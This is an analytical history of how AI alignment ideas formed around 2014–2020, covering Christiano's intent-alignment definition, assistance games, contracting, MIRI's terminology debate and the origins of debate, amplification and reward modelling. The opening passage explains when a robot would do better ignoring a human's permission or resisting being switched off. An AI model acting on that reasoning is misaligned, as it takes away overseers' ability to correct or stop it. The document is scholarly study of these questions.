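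This reason gets weaker as the robot becomes more certain what the action is worth, and it disappears once the robot knows. It also depends on the human's judgement. In this example, if she chose wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time, the robot would do better by acting without her permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. A very capable AI might come to see adults the same way. Christiano's argument for corrigibility relied instead on people's wish to stay in control.

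Assistance games also leave out much of what makes Christiano's problem hard. Their designers assume that the robot has the right objective, but with machine learning that objective would have to come from training. The robot also needs a model of how people choose, so Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to inferring values from behaviour still applies. Even small games were hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a faster method, tested on a cooking task with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes. The researchers said they were still far from solving the problem in the real world.

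Russell presented the Berkeley approach to general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which kept learning people's preferences at the centre. He and his colleagues could pursue both value learning and an AI that tries to help, because the robot in their approach learns what people value in order to help them.

The first paper on assistance games probably owed little to Christiano. It doesn't cite him, and it builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had been working on since 1998. But the two groups knew each other's work. Christiano was at Berkeley when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, which discusses assistance games and thanks Hadfield-Menell for helpful conversations. Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of both Berkeley papers, was also listing OpenAI as an affiliation by the second. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that their own method could be seen as an assistance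 game in which the human can only state preferences. So the Berkeley work may have influenced Christiano.

### Employers, contracts and unwritten rules

Christiano's comparison between an AI and a human assistant has a precedent in economics. A *principal-agent problem* arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests may differ. For example, a shop owner may want her salesman to advise customers honestly, while the salesman, who works on commission, wants to sell the most expensive phone. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, applied this idea to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology think tank, he described two such problems. The first is getting an AI project's engineers to act in the interests of the people who fund it. The second, which Bostrom called the *control problem*, is getting the AI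 itself to act in people's interests.

Christiano first used Bostrom's term and called his blog "AI Control". He later explained that the control problem includes any way of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, such as keeping it on a secure computer. He used "alignment" to mean avoiding that difference in the first place.

Ideas probably also travelled in the other direction. In slides from January 2017, Bostrom (2017) named "scalable control" as a problem to solve and listed approval-maximising agents, imitation agents and corrigibility among the research topics. Approval-maximising agents sound very like Christiano's approval-directed agents. Christiano was a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when Filan interviewed him in 2021, but we can't infer from this how closely he and Bostrom were in touch in 2017.

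*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) used economics to explain why nobody should expect to write a complete reward function. It compared a reward function to a contract, such as a farmer's agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Contracts have such gaps because people can't foresee everything, writing down every possibility would cost too much, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. AI designers have similar difficulties, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard errors in reward functions as routine and largely unavoidable.

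Incomplete contracts still work because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield adapt an example from *Concrete Problems*, in which a robot gets a reward for moving boxes across a room and a vase of water appears in its path. The robot will ignore the vase and may knock it over. A person hired for the same job would walk around it, even if her contract didn't mention vases, because she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A fixed rule about vases wouldn't be enough for the robot, because the boxes might contain equipment that injured patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution will need AI that can consult social rules outside its reward function, as people do.

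They also draw a lesson about tasks that are hard to measure. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, the makers of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less if they can't reliably reward consideration for other drivers. Scalable oversight takes nearly the opposite approach by trying to help people measure what they previously couldn't.

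Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, like Christiano, don't expect anyone to write down all human values beforehand. But they call an AI misaligned whenever its reward function differs from the true welfare of the people concerned, even if the AI means well.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, appeared in April 2018, the same month as Christiano's definition, so it is unlikely to be a response to it. Its argument comes from decades of research in economics and law. Hadfield-Menell also listed OpenAI as an affiliation, so he was likely in contact with Christiano, but he and Hadfield could have made the case about contracts without Christiano.

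### MIRI's limited tasks and the 2017 email thread

Researchers at MIRI had also considered a more modest goal than an AI with a complete account of human values. A limited, *task-directed* AI would carry out particular jobs for its users. In a 2018 discussion with Christiano and Dai, Rob Bensinger of MIRI similarly defined the alignment problem as finding a way to use AGI for at least some ambitious, high-impact things without accidentally causing anything terrible by the operator's standards. For example, people might use it to design a vaccine without also asking it to decide how society should be run. Bensinger distinguished this from building an AI that could safely do everything the operator might want, which people sometimes called the "full" alignment problem.

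Bensinger and Christiano both left disagreements between people out of the alignment problem. But Bensinger's definition covers outcomes as well as what the AI is trying to do. He thought an aligned system should fail gracefully even when its developers hadn't foreseen what would go wrong. An AI that released a dangerous virus while sincerely trying to make a vaccine could be aligned in Christiano's sense but not in Bensinger's.

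MIRI discussed the word "alignment" directly with Christiano. By his account, several people had told him they disliked the term "control problem". In 2017, Bensinger started an email thread with about a dozen people who often used the word "alignment", many of them from MIRI, and proposed using "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. Bensinger later explained that he meant the principal-agent problem between people and AI, which was how Christiano had been using "control problem". Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology and followed the others.

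Christiano later thought that he had misunderstood part of Bensinger's proposal. People in the thread had suggested a compromise definition: coping with an AI that isn't trying to do what people want, either by aligning its incentives or by limiting the damage. Christiano's 2018 definition covers only aligning the AI's incentives. He thought the difference mattered little in practice, because he knew of no work MIRI considered important that his definition would exclude.

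Before this change, Christiano had used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI systems that share human values, which included clarifying what those values are. He had already been working on other approaches for several years when he changed his use of the term.

How much Christiano took from MIRI depends on what MIRI meant by "alignment". He pointed to an early MIRI text that calls a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he thought was basically his own definition. Dai preferred the broader meaning and thought it should have priority because MIRI had used it first. The early wording partly supports Christiano, since it describes an AI by its goals. But it doesn't mention an operator, and a goal can be beneficial without being what the operator wants.

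During the 2018 discussion, Dai warned Christiano that readers who knew the word from MIRI would misunderstand him, and told him to write a post explaining his concept and how it differed from similar ones. Christiano later told Bensinger that he had written a post to clarify his definition, almost certainly *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*.

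## Whether the essays caused the change

When Christiano published his definition of alignment in April 2018, he was already at OpenAI, training AI systems on human judgements. His essay, which best states the new aim, may therefore have described work he had already begun. It may also have drawn other researchers into that work, or it may have mattered little because machine-learning teams were running into the same problems on their own. Any answer about whether the essays caused the change is an inference from dates, reference lists, careers and what people later said about their own views.

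### Three explanations and what they predict

The essays may have changed researchers' minds. They gave a reason to stop looking for a complete human utility function, since a person's behaviour fits any set of values, and they suggested what to do instead. The case is strongest if it includes Christiano's older blog essays, which described approval-directed agents and early versions of amplification. If this explanation is right, the essays should predate the teams' plans, the papers should cite or credit them, and researchers should recall changing course because of them.

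Alternatively, the teams may have reached the same ideas through ordinary machine learning. Leike and colleagues begin their case for reward modelling by noting that games come with a score, while answering emails and running a business don't. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for training AI on tasks that people can't judge, the first being that AI could then do more kinds of work. Irving and colleagues arrive at debate in small steps from standard practice. People can demonstrate some tasks and can only judge others, and they need help finding flaws that are too subtle for them to notice. An engineer could follow this reasoning without any theory of human values. If this is what happened, the papers should draw mostly on machine learning, and people with no connection to the essayists should have proposed similar methods.

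It is also possible that a change in thinking led the same few people to write the essays and run the research. If so, the names on the essays, papers and team plans should overlap, and their change in thinking should predate the essays.

More than one explanation can be true. A researcher might change her mind because of an experiment, write an essay about it, and later hire someone who read the essay.

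### What the dates rule out

| Date | Essays and forum | Papers and team plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Christiano's essays on approval-directed agents and narrow value learning | |
| 2016 | | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Christiano as a co-author |
| 2017 | Christiano's essay on corrigibility | OpenAI and DeepMind's experiment on learning from comparisons |
| April 2018 | Christiano's definition of alignment, on his blog | OpenAI's Charter |
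| May 2018 | | Debate (Irving and colleagues) |
| October 2018 | Alignment Forum launches on the 29th, with series by Christiano and Shah | Amplification (Christiano and colleagues), before the launch |
| November 2018 | Christiano's definition appears again on the forum | Recursive reward modelling (Leike and colleagues) |
| February 2019 | Shah's series ends | |
| 2020 | | Reflection team's plan for GPT-3 |

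The debate and amplification papers came out before the two forum series, so the series can't have caused them. Leike and colleagues published their paper the month after the launch. It sets out a detailed research plan, and they thank 38 people for their feedback. Judging by how long such a paper takes to write, they had almost certainly chosen its direction before Shah's first post appeared.

Christiano's definition is harder to rule out as a cause, because it came a month before the debate paper and seven months before the one on reward modelling. But Irving and colleagues mention useful discussions at a Future of Humanity Institute retreat in January 2018, so they had probably begun working on debate by then, three months before the definition appeared. Christiano was also one of the debate paper's three authors, so his views could have shaped it even if he had never published the essay.

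Christiano's older essays came early enough to have caused the change. He was describing approval-directed agents three years before he joined OpenAI, and before any of the papers in the table appeared. If essays did redirect the teams, the early blog posts are much more likely to have done so than the forum series.

### What the papers cite

None of the three papers cites Christiano's definition or anything from Shah's series. Irving and colleagues revised the debate paper after October 2018, as its citation of the amplification paper shows, but they still cited no forum essays.

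Both groups cite websites, so a reluctance to do so doesn't explain the missing citations. Irving and colleagues cite a blog post about belief in evolution, a radio episode and one of Yudkowsky's web pages. Leike and colleagues cite a LessWrong post by Garrabrant, an Arbital page and MIRI's copy of *Embedded Agency*, which was another of the forum's launch series and only weeks old. Leike and colleagues were evidently reading new work by alignment researchers and were willing to cite it, so the missing citations are mild evidence that neither the definition nor Shah's series shaped their plan.

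Leike and colleagues do cite one essay by Christiano, *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017), listing it with Soares's paper on value learning among earlier work whose definitions of the problem they build on. They then give three "desiderata" of their own. A solution should keep working as agents become superhuman, cost no more than training an unaligned agent, and be good enough in practice even if it isn't perfect. The cost requirement resembles what Christiano later called the alignment tax. The shared word "desiderata" and the shared concern about cost are weak evidence of influence, and what influence they suggest comes from Christiano's work before 2018.

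An essay can also influence a paper that doesn't cite it. The amplification paper cites none of the blog posts in which Christiano developed the method. It compares amplification with AlphaZero and with *expert iteration*, a similar way of training programs to play board games, so someone who had only the reference list might conclude that the idea came from game-playing AI. Papers written for machine-learning researchers can therefore make a project look more independent of the essays than it was.

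The clearest written evidence of influence is in *Concrete Problems* (2016), where Amodei and colleagues discussed scalable oversight and credited Christiano's blog. Two years later, Leike and colleagues described scalable oversight as a narrower version of the problem they wanted to solve. They cite *Concrete Problems* but not Christiano's blog post, so part of their plan may have come from the post indirectly.

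Neither company needed the forum's reprints for the main argument against inferring values, since the reward modelling and amplification papers both use that argument without citing the reprints.

### Who was working with whom

Christiano contributed to nearly all of this work. He wrote the definition and many of the essays, and co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and the papers on the comparisons experiment, debate, and amplification. He also wrote the Reflection team's plan and helped manage the work on book summaries. According to Filan, by 2021 he had moved to the Alignment Research Center and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He was also on the board of Ought, the nonprofit that had tested factored cognition, so Ought's interest in the hypothesis is not clearly independent of his.

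Leike links DeepMind and OpenAI. While at DeepMind, he worked with Christiano on the 2017 experiment. His 2018 paper cites another study of Atari games, which he wrote that year with Irving and Amodei of OpenAI and several others. He commented on early versions of the debate paper, and Christiano, Irving and Amodei gave him detailed feedback on reward modelling. He later moved to OpenAI and, after Christiano left, ran the team that Christiano had helped to start.

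Both men also knew people at MIRI long before 2018. The same reference list includes a 2014 paper on the prisoner's dilemma by Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, and a 2016 paper on game theory by Leike, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor. The people who wrote about utility functions and the people who ran machine-learning experiments did not need a forum to meet each other.

Shah also commented on the debate paper before it came out, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He then wrote the value learning series and later joined DeepMind. The plan he helped write there in 2025 separates misalignment from honest mistakes, much as his 2018 comment had separated motivation from competence. The resemblance suggests that the comment may have shaped the plan, but this is an inference. Shah is the best example of someone taking an idea from the forum into a company's plans, though it took several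 years and he had to join the company himself.

OpenAI and DeepMind shared co-authors, drafts and eventually staff, so their proposals can't count as two independent discoveries. Better evidence of independence comes from the earlier work on learning from comparisons by Akrour and colleagues, the Berkeley papers on assistance games, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument from contracts. These could have led a machine-learning team to reward modelling or to an AI that tries to help, but they don't include anything like amplification, from which debate developed.

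The overlap between people fits the third explanation well, but it doesn't explain why those people changed their minds. For Christiano, the essays came first, and he seems to have joined OpenAI with much of the research plan already worked out on his blog. He later said he had stayed there so long largely because he wanted to help start this kind of alignment work. His essays could shape the team without persuading any of its other members, because he joined it himself.

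### What researchers said about their own views

Shah is the clearest case of a researcher who changed his mind. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), a podcast interview released that December, he said he had been in the field for only 15 or 16 months. He had arrived thinking that researchers should infer the correct utility function and have an AI optimise it, but he had moved a long way from this view by the time he was assembling the series.

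He gave his own research as part of the reason. He had been using neural networks to learn people's biases along with their goals. Instead of the usual assumption that people plan perfectly, he tried weaker ones, such as that people are often close to rational and make similar plans for similar tasks. This helped somewhat in simplified settings, but he thought the results were more discouraging than encouraging.

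Shah also worried about what would happen if the method worked. Someone who believes that everyone's vote should count equally may not have considered a world in which people can copy themselves as software, where one person could make a million copies and decide an election. He thought people might have to live in such a world before they knew what they wanted from it, so an AI that learned their values today and optimised them forever would go wrong in ways nobody could predict.

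Neither reason depends on the forum series. Shah also said that accepting corrigibility as a goal was a big change and took some time, but he didn't say who had convinced him. Christiano had published his essay on corrigibility in 2017, around the time Shah entered the field, and Shah read a draft of the debate paper within a year. Christiano's writing may well have influenced him, but this is a guess based on the dates. Shah thought most of his changes of view came from spending a year learning about a subject he had known almost nothing about.

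He told the Future of Life Institute that he focused on utility functions because other people in the field still believed in the old approach. He also guessed that most researchers working on inverse reinforcement learning, amplification or debate would agree that nobody should infer one utility function and optimise it for the long term. If he was right both times, most specialists had given up the old approach by the end of 2018, but many other people still believed in it.

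Christiano's account of his motives is evidence that the change did not come only from machine-learning practice. In an interview during his time at OpenAI, he said he had reasoned from the goal of doing the most good for the most people down to writing a particular piece of machine-learning code. He had begun thinking about AI many years earlier because he feared that people would hand over the future to machines with different goals. He then looked at how people were building AI and concluded that the technical problem was real.

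Leike and Irving gave shorter accounts in their papers. Irving's statement that debate came out of amplification is direct evidence of its origin. Leike's description of recursive reward modelling as an instance of amplification is weaker evidence, because researchers often notice only afterwards that their idea fits a colleague's framework.

The LessWrong curator who promoted the last post in Shah's series wrote that it had "helped me understand a perspective that previously seemed foreign to me", and thought it had done the same for many others. A reader of Shah's 2018 comment called it the best short argument they had seen for building something that doesn't look like a maximiser. In the LessWrong review of 2018 posts, someone nominated Christiano's definition because it had crystallised their view of the core problem, but added that they had probably had similar intuitions before.

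These readers mostly say that the essays made an idea clearer. Only the curator, who didn't agree with everything in them, reports a substantial change of mind. People who were unaffected by the essays were much less likely to write about them, so these comments can't show how common such changes were.

### Effects on plans, words, hiring and newcomers

The evidence that the essays caused the change is strongest for research plans. The forum series had little or no effect on the three oversight schemes, because their inventors had already developed them. There is fairly strong evidence that Christiano's earlier blog essays mattered, since Amodei and colleagues credited them at the time and amplification first appeared in them. The evidence for the 2018 definition is somewhere between the two, because it could have influenced later plans, but Christiano was helping to write those plans anyway.

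Vocabulary changed more slowly than the research. A month after Christiano published his definition, Irving and colleagues, including Christiano, opened the debate paper with the problem of aligning an agent's actions "with the values and preferences of humans". The amplification paper mentions "misaligned behavior" in its abstract but describes its larger aim as building "robustly beneficial AI systems". In the interview about his motives, the host introduced Christiano as someone working on aligning AI with human values, and moments later Christiano described his work as building AI systems that are trying to do what people want.

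There is nonetheless good evidence that the essays changed how people talked. Other writers linked to the definition for years, and Christiano was still using it when he explained "intent alignment" to Filan in 2021. The term is distinctive enough to trace, unlike a general idea such as "doing what users want", which any software company might adopt. But the original essay doesn't account for all of the term's spread, which also depended on Christiano repeating it in talks, interviews and a job advertisement.

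The evidence that the essays helped recruitment is weak. Christiano's 2020 advertisement for the Reflection team used the vocabulary of his essays, and readers discussed those terms in the comments. After he left OpenAI, someone on LessWrong asked him whether people interested in alignment should still apply there, and he was tentatively enthusiastic. This suggests that potential applicants trusted his advice, perhaps partly because of his writing, but it doesn't show that anyone applied because of an essay. Christiano estimated that the number of people working full time on safety had grown about twice as fast as the AI field, but many of them would probably have come anyway as AI became more prominent. Measuring the essays' effect would require knowing what applicants had read before they applied.

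The effect on newcomers' beliefs was probably larger, though the evidence is only moderate. Shah had started with the old picture, and Lucas Perry, who interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute, said he had shared the same misconceptions and seen them in other people. The value learning series addressed those misconceptions in order, on a site designed to bring new people in. Together with the curator's note, this makes it likely that the series saved some newcomers the year that Shah had needed, but nobody compared newcomers who had read the series with those who hadn't.

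### What might have happened without the essays

The debate and amplification papers were already out when the Alignment Forum launched with the two series by Christiano and Shah. Without the series, Leike and colleagues would still have published their paper a few weeks later, and Christiano would still have written the Reflection team's plan, which would probably have looked much the same. The main losses would have been outside the teams. Newcomers would have had to piece the argument together from old blog posts and conference papers, and there would have been fewer public disagreements like those Dai and Kosoy had about the definition.

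It would have mattered much more if Christiano had never written his blog at all. *Concrete Problems* would have lost one of its inspirations. Amplification might have appeared later or not at all, and debate, which grew out of it, might not have appeared either. Reward modelling would probably have been developed anyway, because other researchers had already published the basic method. This comparison is speculative, but it suggests that whether the essays caused the change depends heavily on which essays one means.

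The teams might also have moved in this direction because language models improved quickly from 2019. Christiano and colleagues had expected that realistic tests of amplification might need a good language model to imitate the human. Debates in ordinary language also needed better models. Once such models existed, both kinds of experiment became possible, and companies had a commercial reason to care about what users want. Because the models learned a great deal about human values from text, researchers also had less reason to infer those values from behaviour.

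Language models came too late to have prompted the 2018 papers, but they may explain why their ideas lasted. If GPT-3 had been no more useful than earlier models, debate and amplification might have remained proposals with a few toy experiments. OpenAI would also have had a reason to train its models to follow instructions even if nobody had defined intent alignment.

How the Reflection team divided its time helps to separate these influences. The team put a fifth of its effort into the product that customers were using, and most of its effort into the problem that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling were meant to solve. A team that cared only about making GPT-3 more helpful would probably have put far more into the product.
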